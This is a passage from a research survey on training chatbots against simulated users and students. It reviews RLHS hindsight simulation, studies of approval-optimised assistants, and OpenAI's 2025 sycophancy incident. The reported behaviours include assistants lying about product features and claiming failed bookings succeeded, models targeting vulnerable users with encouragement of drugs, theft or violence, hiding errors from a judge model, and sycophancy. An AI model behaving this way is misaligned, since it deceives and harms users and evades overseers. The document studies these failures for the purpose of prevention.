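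In one problem, the simulated student had answered 13 for the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned feedback discussed only which terms belong inside the bars. The model replied that it had forgotten absolute values can't be negative, and gave the correct answer. It had solved the problem again using its own knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems generally had lower selective flip scores, so using a stronger model doesn't fix this.

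The prompts never stated the misconception, so the models may not have known which mistake to maintain. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by having the models explain their wrong answers before receiving feedback. The stronger models gave explanations that matched the misconception but still abandoned it after the feedback. The study did not compare the models with real students, some of whom would also find the right answer after learning that theirs was wrong. Even so, students with a firm misconception seem unlikely to correct 93 per cent of their answers after generic feedback.

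A simulated student like this would be a poor source of preference pairs for training a tutor. Suppose one piece of feedback diagnoses the mistake correctly and another incorrectly, and GPT-OSS 120B responds to each separately. At the rates in the table, the two outcomes would differ in only about 10 per cent of cases. In roughly four out of ten of those, the incorrect diagnosis would lead to the better outcome, and DPO would train the tutor to prefer it.

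The numbers don't transfer directly to PROF, whose simulated students were trained on real revisions rather than only prompted. Training can make simulated students more selective. After Do and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3 4B on examples of the desired behaviour, its selective flip score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a second set that drew finer distinctions between misconceptions. DPO after SFT made little further difference, while GRPO brought more consistent gains.

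Making a simulated student behave like a particular real one is harder. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict students' next messages in real maths tutoring chats. Models trained with SFT on real dialogues matched the type of message, such as a maths answer, about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. But when the real student made a mistake, the SFT models made the same one only 7 to 8 per cent of the time. DPO on an average of seven realism measures improved most of those measures but reduced the rate of matching mistakes to between 5 and 6 per cent.

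STaR-GATE's role-player only has to reveal what a person would reveal when asked, not hold a misconception. It may be too forthcoming, though. Zara's persona describes her as reticent, but the simulated Zara volunteered a professional weakness that her persona never mentions. The trained model's best advice depended on that reply.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models trained as helpful assistants are poor at simulating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. Real users often write carelessly and reveal what they want bit by bit. When Naous and colleagues replaced the usual simulated user with a model trained to behave this way, GPT-4o's performance in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents with simulated users who describe their needs less completely.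 After training, some agents acted without asking the user to confirm.

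## Advice scored after its consequences have been simulated

A customer who has just received shopping advice may not yet know whether it was any good. If the customer rates it immediately, a false but welcome answer can score best. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore had simulated customers rate a sales assistant after learning how their purchases had turned out. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), but it also works with DPO.

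### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how useful it will be, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. A customer who hears that a cheap television has 8K resolution expects to be pleased with it. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards an assistant for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

Liang and colleagues call the rater's prediction the foresight value. The hindsight value is the total reward the person actually receives from their actions, with later rewards discounted. When a simulator supplies the outcomes, the average over its possible outcomes is the expected hindsight value. Without the paper's time subscripts, the two are:

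$$\text{Foresight:}\quad \overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big]$$

$$\text{Hindsight:}\quad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big]$$

The symbols are:

- $z^H$ is the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what the assistant has led them to believe.
- $s$ is the state of the world at that moment, such as the television's real resolution.
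- $EU(s, z^H)$ is the reward the person can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on what they believe.
- $b^H$ is the person's own estimate of the state of the world, which depends on $z^H$.
- $P^W$ is the simulator's estimate of the state of the world.

In both formulas, the person's state of mind affects what they do. Foresight also uses the person's beliefs to predict the result, while hindsight uses the simulator.

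Suppose no television in a shop has 8K resolution, but the assistant convinces a customer that there is a 95 per cent chance that one of them does. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. After an honest answer the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating. With an accurate simulator, the hindsight value of the lie is −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

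### A shop with hidden product details

Liang and colleagues built shopping scenarios from products with eight features and a price. The assistant sees a table of these details, although some entries are unspecified. The customer can't see the features and sometimes can't see the prices either. One preference pair takes four steps:

1. A simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, asks the assistant for a product with a required feature.
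2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The simulation reveals the outcome. With partial hindsight, the customer receives limited information, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer receives the full information.
4. The customer compares the service with that of a second store, and the preferred conversation becomes the better output in the pair.

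For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other assistants on immediate feedback, which skips the third step.

They measured the results with a separate utility score that the customer's opinion can't affect. It is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product without the required feature. A suitable product scores 1, unless the customer also cares about price. In that case, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Three of the published conversations, one for each case, give these scores:

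| Customer's requirement | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8K television; none available | Buys nothing | 0 |
| 8K television; none available | Buys a 4K model for $1,021 | −1 |
| Dishwasher with adjustable racks, as cheap as possible | Pays $950 when a suitable one costs $770 | 770/950 ≈ 0.81 |

The first two customers had the same televisions to choose from. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told one customer that none had 8K resolution, while an assistant trained on immediate feedback told the other that two did. The second customer chose the cheaper of those two.

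### High ratings for bad purchases

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants. For each model, they collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. They used the pairs directly for DPO and also to train a reward model for PPO. They then tested the assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues gave full results for Llama-2-7B. They rescaled customer ratings from five points to a range of −1 to 1:

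| Feedback | DPO: rating | DPO: utility | PPO: rating | PPO: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The DPO assistant trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. Yet at least 51 per cent of its customers must have bought something unsuitable, because no other outcome has a negative utility. Its ratings rose during training while utility fell, whereas both rose when the assistant was trained on hindsight feedback.

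Partial hindsight raised the DPO assistant's utility by 0.69 compared with immediate feedback. Much of that gain could come from preventing bad purchases, since an assistant that talked every customer out of buying would score 0. But the final average was positive, at 0.18, so some customers must have bought suitable products. The highest possible average is below 1 because some scenarios offer nothing suitable.

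With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, and the difference was statistically significant. This is probably partly because PPO samples continually, so it has more chances to find claims that score highly on the reward model, but Liang and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

Each DPO run used one dataset collected in advance, so the results don't show what repeated rounds would do, or whether hindsight would prevent the manipulation that can develop over repeated rounds of training on approval. In a second round, the customer would judge whatever new habits the assistant had picked up, and hindsight might correct or reward them. Generating one full set of pairs took more than two days, so a few extra rounds would have been feasible.

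### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulator makes mistakes. As long as those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says, the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them.

This is correct, but it doesn't remove every incentive to mislead. Suppose the simulator puts the chance that a television has 8K resolution at $q$, whatever the assistant says. The expected value of buying it is $q - (1 - q)$, or $2q - 1$. If $q$ is 0.2, buying scores −0.6 and an honest answer that leads to no purchase scores 0, so training favours honesty even though the simulator is unsure. If $q$ is wrongly set at 0.7, buying scores 0.4, and training favours persuading the customer to buy a television that doesn't meet their needs. The assistant can therefore learn where $q$ is too high. A similar risk arose with the crystal generator when a physics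 model underestimated a structure's energy.

The main shop experiment gives little evidence about this problem. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues describe the revealed outcome as ground truth. The product table determines whether a television has 8K resolution, and nothing the assistant says can change it. The outcomes are therefore independent of the conversation, but also accurate.

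If a language model simulates the outcomes instead, developers can keep the conversation out of its prompt. This is easy when the consequences depend on a single choice, such as which television to buy, but harder when they depend on how someone follows the advice. A simulator for study advice, for example, may need a summary of what the student now plans to do and why, which could include the assistant's false claims.

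The assistant can still influence a rating given after the outcome has been simulated, because the customer considers the earlier conversation as well as the outcome. In the dishwasher example, an assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, although the $770 model had them too, and the customer bought the more expensive one. Checking the purchase would confirm that its racks were adjustable but would not reveal the cheaper alternative. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the assistant's statement was also false. Oracle hindsight could expose the false statement by revealing the details of the other products.

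The analysis also treats the person's preferences as fixed. An assistant could persuade a customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter, and the customer might then be happy with a 4K television even in hindsight. The purchase would still be unsuitable by the utility score, but the preference pair might not reflect that.

Hindsight must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that cutting off the simulation after $N$ steps can change the measured difference between two assistants by at most

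$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied at each step, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum error is about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. These error limits assume the simulated steps are accurate. A buyer can see a television's resolution as soon as it arrives, but the effects of career or health advice could take many steps to appear.

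Scoring advice by its consequences rewards honesty only when honesty leads to better outcomes, even if those consequences are predicted perfectly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes a task in which a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live more healthily. If the nutritionist lied and the patient became healthier as a result, a score based on health alone would reward the lie. The paper also measures falsehoods and deception directly, which could detect such a lie.

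### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 participants recruited online. Both versions were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant had one shopping task with a required feature. They could ask about the feature or the price, read a reply generated in advance, and then buy a product or leave.

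Participants rated the assistant immediately after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which Liang and colleagues used to measure regret. The averages were:

| Measure | Immediate-feedback assistant | Hindsight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
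| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Liang and colleagues found that higher immediate ratings went with higher utility for the hindsight assistant, but they found no significant correlation for the other.

The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret are large and, according to the reported tests, unlikely to be due to chance. But the study used only ten scenarios, with ten people using each assistant in each one. The replies were prepared in advance, so results from people who asked the same assistant the same question aren't fully independent evidence about how it behaves. The fall in the hallucination rate from 80 per cent to 0 has the same limitation, since it comes from those ten scenarios.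 The hindsight assistant did better in most scenarios, but a larger set would give a better estimate of its advantage.

The consequences were simulated for the participants too. They learned from a screen whether an imaginary purchase was suitable, but did not spend their own money or use the product. People who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had wrongly told them that no product qualified, their second rating could not reflect the missed opportunity.

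In a separate check of the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten pairs, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but a simulated customer with a true agreement rate of 75 per cent would still match the majority on all ten pairs about once in 18 attempts.

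### False claims without false beliefs

Later work examined what immediate feedback had changed in the assistants. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same trained models on 3,600 shop scenarios. They focused on the cheapest product, where a false claim is especially tempting, and varied whether the assistant's information showed that the required feature was present, absent or unknown. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present:

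| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After immediate-feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training changed the model's claims much more than it changed these beliefs. The model had mostly kept track of the truth but had become less likely to report it.

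This result matters for RLHS because Liang and colleagues propose that a model's own predictions could supply the simulated outcomes. If training for approval had damaged those predictions as much as the model's claims, they would be a poor source of hindsight. The result suggests that a misleading assistant could still be a usable simulator, at least for facts already in its prompt, though predicting the effects of advice over months is harder.

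Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods and other topics that models tend to answer falsely. Hindsight training on shop conversations improved accuracy over the original models, while immediate-feedback training reduced it. The July 2026 version of *RLHS* added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and hindsight training again worked better. It also reported gains on two more benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM. These additions make it less likely that the benefit depends on something peculiar to the shop.

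### Asking for a better forecast instead

Asking raters to think ahead takes fewer resources than simulating consequences. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters rank advice twice, first by what the person seeking it would most want now and then by what would help them make progress. This separates comfort from usefulness, but the second ranking is still a forecast, and a rater who believes a false claim in the advice could get both rankings wrong.

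*MONA* (2025) deliberately rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how much it improves future prospects, rather than for what later happens. This is meant to stop an agent from learning a long sequence of steps that exploits a flaw in the final score, since the agent has little reason to pursue a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see. The agent can still win approval for a single misleading action, a problem that *MONA* treats as easier to address.

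The two methods therefore guard against different failures. In the shop, hindsight is the safer basis for a score because the customer can't see the product table, while the final outcome is easy to check. If an agent can tamper with the records that determine the outcome, a well-informed overseer's forecast may be more reliable.

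## Rising approval from simulated users alongside worsening behaviour

Liang and colleagues trained each shopping assistant on a single batch of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) alternated between collecting ratings and training, so in each round the model could build on whatever had pleased its simulated users in the last. They started with the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rewarded it for immediate approval. Its ratings rose while its behaviour became more harmful.

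### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single replies at almost no cost. This feedback doesn't come in the pairs that DPO needs, so Williams and colleagues used KTO. In a post with the same title as their paper, they describe KTO as basically DPO without the pairs. It pushes DPO's log-ratio up for good replies and down for bad ones, comparing each with a shared baseline instead of a second reply.

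The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulated user's model gives to each, so a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 9 give a score of 8.4. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations yield ten good examples and ten bad ones, and the rest are not used. After one pass of KTO on these examples, the updated model holds conversations with new users.

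In most runs, each opening situation led to only one conversation, so a reply could rank near the top partly because its user was easy to please. This can't happen when DPO compares two replies to the same user.

Early in the project, Williams and colleagues used expert iteration instead of KTO, fine-tuning the latest model only on the highest-rated conversations. They report similar results, but slower and less reliable progress. Their account is brief, but it suggests that the harm comes from what the ratings reward rather than from KTO itself.

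### Four settings

| Setting | Situation | What earns high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | The user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger | Support for the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | A reply that doesn't mention the error |
| Advice on risky actions | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication | Replies that make the user feel good; users who go ahead enjoy it and may rate later replies higher |
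| Politics | The user asks for an opinion on a political question | Agreement with the user's ideology |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the replies in three of the settings. GPT-4o-mini rated them in the risky-actions setting, where Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.

The instructions to the simulated raters largely determine which replies score well, except where users differ, as described below. In the therapy setting, for example, a user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore tests whether the model learns to find and exploit such preferences despite its earlier safety training, not how common those preferences are.

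### Ratings level off after behaviour has changed

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy-like conversations, the model began to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, questioned whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. When users asked about risky actions, it left out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. In political conversations, it already tended to agree with users before training, and it came to endorse even their most extreme views. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

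The average ratings, out of 10, were:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky actions | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The size of the increase in approval is a poor measure of the harm. The rating for advice on risky actions rose by only 1.15 points, yet the model became much more likely to lead users to take the action they were unsure about.

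Williams and colleagues trained until the rating levelled off and then evaluated the model from the highest-rated round, as they expect a developer would. This is a poor stopping rule when simulated users approve of harmful replies, because the highest-rated model can be one of the most harmful. In the shopping and laboratory simulators, researchers could at least see from falling test scores that extra rounds were doing damage. Here they get no such warning from the rating.

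Behaviour can keep changing after ratings plateau, as long as the changes leave the average about the same. Suppose a user wants to spend the rent money on a handbag. One reply calls the bag a well-deserved treat, and another adds a plan for hiding the purchase from the user's partner. If the user rates both 9, the model can move from the first reply to the second without changing the average rating. The scale also stops at 10, so once the average reaches 9.62, it can rise by at most 0.38, however much the behaviour changes.

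The study can't show whether harm kept growing after the plateau, because training ended there. Finding out would take more rounds of training and a separate measure of behaviour. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge most transcripts for harm or deception, and for risky actions they counted how often the user went ahead. A developer could use similar measures to decide when to stop training, although a judge can miss subtle manipulation, as their attempts at filtering showed.

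### When only 2 per cent of users reward harm

Most people with an addiction probably don't want a therapist to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rate harmful support highly, and others, who prefer appropriate advice. The model saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced by it, and the others as independent.

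Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. In one comparison, two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner, differ only in the notes on his character and send the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model praises the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gameable Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

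The ratings show how well this works:

| Model | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2 per cent gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Everyone else strongly disliked the model trained only with gameable users, so an ordinary trial would probably have exposed the problem. The model trained on the mixed group pleased both kinds of user more than before. If 2 per cent of users were gameable, the overall average would rise from about 6.74 to 7.13, with gameable users contributing only 0.04 of the 0.39-point gain. A developer watching the average would almost certainly not notice what had happened to the gameable users.

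The mixed-group model gained only about half as much approval from gameable users as the model trained on them alone, so it may have exploited them less. However, the post reports that the harm to gameable users barely changed with their share of the population. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. Selecting the highest- and lowest-rated conversations for training may also help the model learn from a small group. If all conversations are ranked together and gameable users give low ratings to safe advice, these users could supply up to a third of the thumbs-down examples despite being only 2 per cent of the population.

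The model could also learn to target users by a trait unrelated to vulnerability. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the telling character traits with hints about a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When both groups had identical opening situations, it could tell them apart only through conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. Removing sensitive notes from a chatbot's memory would therefore make targeting less accurate but would not necessarily stop it, and the errors would expose other users to harm.

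### Adding safety data and filtering the conversations

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing existing safety datasets into every round, splitting their preference pairs into good and bad examples for KTO. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety data made up to 75 per cent of the training set, possibly because general safety examples don't cover the users and situations in which harmful replies earn high ratings. The model can learn from both sets of data by behaving well in one context and badly in the other.

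The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training, using a simple yes-or-no question, a longer list of principles or a five-point harm scale. Another version used vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of leaving them out. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy-like talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour. Eventually the judge vetoed nearly all the therapy conversations. The post suggests that the model extrapolated. If mildly indulgent replies consistently get more approval than firm ones, training makes the model more indulgent, possibly more so than any example in the data. This is plausible, but harmful conversations that the judge missed could also have contributed. Training on data with every harmful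 example removed by hand would help to separate the two explanations.

In booking and advice on risky actions, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. One user was considering a film festival but worried about reading subtitles, and the search for tickets failed. The three versions of the model responded differently:

- The original model admitted to a technical problem and offered to try again.
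- After training on user ratings, the model invented a $50 weekend pass and offered to book it.
- After training with the veto, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer before buying tickets.

The last reply is harder to catch because it doesn't falsely claim a booking, but it still hides the error and steers the user away from the purchase. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, and another form appears. Filtering changes which conversations enter the training set, but the user's approval still determines which of the remaining ones count as good.

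### Standard tests miss most of the change

Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. The first column below shows how much a user's suggested answer affects the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second shows how much the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third shows the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower is better in all three columns.

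| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

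The booking model lied to its users but scored the same as the original model. The model trained with safety data scored much better than the original on all three tests, although the data did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. Safety data can therefore make a harmful model look safe.

The harmful behaviour sometimes spread to other tasks. The model trained on advice about risky actions also lied about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But the therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored 2.89 on bookings, almost the same as before training, so testing it there would not have revealed its harmful behaviour. Adding the character traits of gameable users to the test prompts might expose such a model, but developers would first have to know which traits to add, and the favourite-colour result shows that these could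 be almost anything.

Asking the model to reason privately before replying didn't solve the problem either. The model usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts.

### Are the simulated users too easy to please?

The simulations are unrealistic in several ways. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take dangerous risks don't reliably enjoy the results. The gameable therapy users also reward harmful support much more consistently than real people would. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent the public, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, because the model can learn to target that minority.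 They expect such users to exist because people like validation, judge replies before the consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does.

This reply addresses how many gameable users there are, but it assumes that a model could learn to identify them from real feedback. Real users often leave no rating, and the same person may reward comfort one day and honesty the next. This would make targeting harder to learn, though a large company could have far more data than this experiment used. The objection is weakest for the booking setting, because even a sensible user cannot see a failed tool call. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users' ratings because they considered it costly and potentially unethical for these topics.

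### Real thumbs-up data at OpenAI

A version of this problem affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in reinforcement learning.

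The warning signs were as weak as in the simulations. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the model because of the positive results.

The episode shows that approval from real users can rise while a model gets worse in ways its developer cares about. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but not that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy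 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, an aim similar to that of scoring advice by its simulated consequences.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this kind of training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the starting model's high-reward replies than among its replies in general. For example, if 10 per cent of a model's replies agree with a mistaken user, but 25 per cent of its top-rated replies do, filtered fine-tuning on the top-rated replies will push the overall share from 10 per cent towards 25. Developers can make this comparison before each round of training, provided they can recognise sycophantic replies and check small groups of users separately.

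*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation for sycophancy. It follows fully open models through every stage of training and finds that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and SFT, before preference training begins. That fits the politics setting, where Llama already tended to agree with users. But the paper studies standard training pipelines rather than repeated training on live user ratings, so it does not measure how much further rewarding approval can increase sycophancy. Llama had already been through its standard training when simulated users began rating it, and in the booking setting it usually admitted the error until KTO trained it not to.

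## Whether gains against simulated users carry over to real people

Most of the conversational training described so far used simulated users, but few of the projects tested the trained models with people. The negotiation models scored lower with people than with copies of themselves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results.

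### One assistant, four simulated users

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. The simulated users all came from a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each simulated user received a summary of what a real person had wanted from a chatbot, such as making a text more concise. The summaries came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The simulated users differed in how they pursued these aims:

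- **Plain role-play:** a prompt tells the model to act as a user, make vague requests and occasionally get things wrong.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message comes from the real person, and the role-playing model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the opening is real, and the prompt often adds a habit such as impatience, frequent typos or going off topic.
- **Fine-tuned user:** the opening is real, and the later messages come from a model that SFT has trained on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

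Everything else stayed the same. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two judge models with access to the user's aim scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. Training used GRPO, an online method, rather than SFT or DPO. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

Differences between the assistants should therefore come from the simulated users or from randomness in training. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulated user, so their margins of error don't include that randomness. They did repeat the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found the same ranking on an automatic benchmark.

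### What people preferred

Each participant received one of three writing tasks, such as a blog post, and chose a topic. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants. Ties count as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant, % | 95% confidence interval |
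|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against plain role-play | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Three days of training against a role-playing model brought no gain that people could detect, although the interval does not rule out a small one. Participants often found the resulting assistant thorough and polished but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user as more personal and attentive to context, but said its responses were sometimes too long.

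The study does not show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning the simulated user, because the fine-tuned user also starts from a real opening message, while the plain role-play user starts from an invented one. Testing the two intermediate versions with real people would have separated these effects, but the study did not do so.

### Openings, personas and simulator size

WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users, does include all four versions. The assistant writes the next reply in an existing conversation, and other models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant whose reply meets more of them wins the comparison.

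| Simulated user in training | Requirements met, % | Win rate over untrained assistant, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1 | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Using real openings raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points. Adding personas raised it by another 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The fine-tuned user's advantage over the best role-player was 3.8 points, so about half of its total advantage over plain role-play came from something other than real openings and personas.

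WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulated user, which learned from users of the same website, although its training data did not include WildBench's own conversations. Its advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding. The human study covered only writing, so its 58 per cent win rate may not apply to tasks with a single right answer.

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulated users:

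| Type of simulated user | Underlying model | Requirements met by the assistant, % |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | Qwen2.5 14B | 57.7 |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3 14B | 57.5 |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3 32B | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 14B | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 32B | 64.8 |

They conclude that larger models make better simulated users only after fine-tuning. The evidence that size helps fine-tuned users is clear, at least between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Size may also help role-playing users slightly, since the assistant trained with Qwen3 32B in that role beat the one trained with Qwen3 14B in 53.3 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. But a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter user gave results at least as good as a role-playing model more than four times its size.

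### Testing an assistant with a user it hasn't met

Studies with people are expensive, so Suh and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to spot gains that may not carry over to real users. In a cross-simulator test, developers train an assistant against one simulated user and test it with another. If the gain shrinks sharply, the assistant has probably adapted to the first simulated user's habits. The test needs only new conversations and scores, so developers could run it after every round of training.

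The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. The later fine-tuned user learned from a separate set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models, and played no part in training:

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
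| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Later fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some test users are easier to satisfy than others, so scores are best compared within a row. The assistant trained with the plain role-player looks as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned user when both are tested with the role-player, but it falls 9.6 points behind when both are tested with the fine-tuned user. A developer who tested only with the role-player used in training would have missed the difference that people later noticed.

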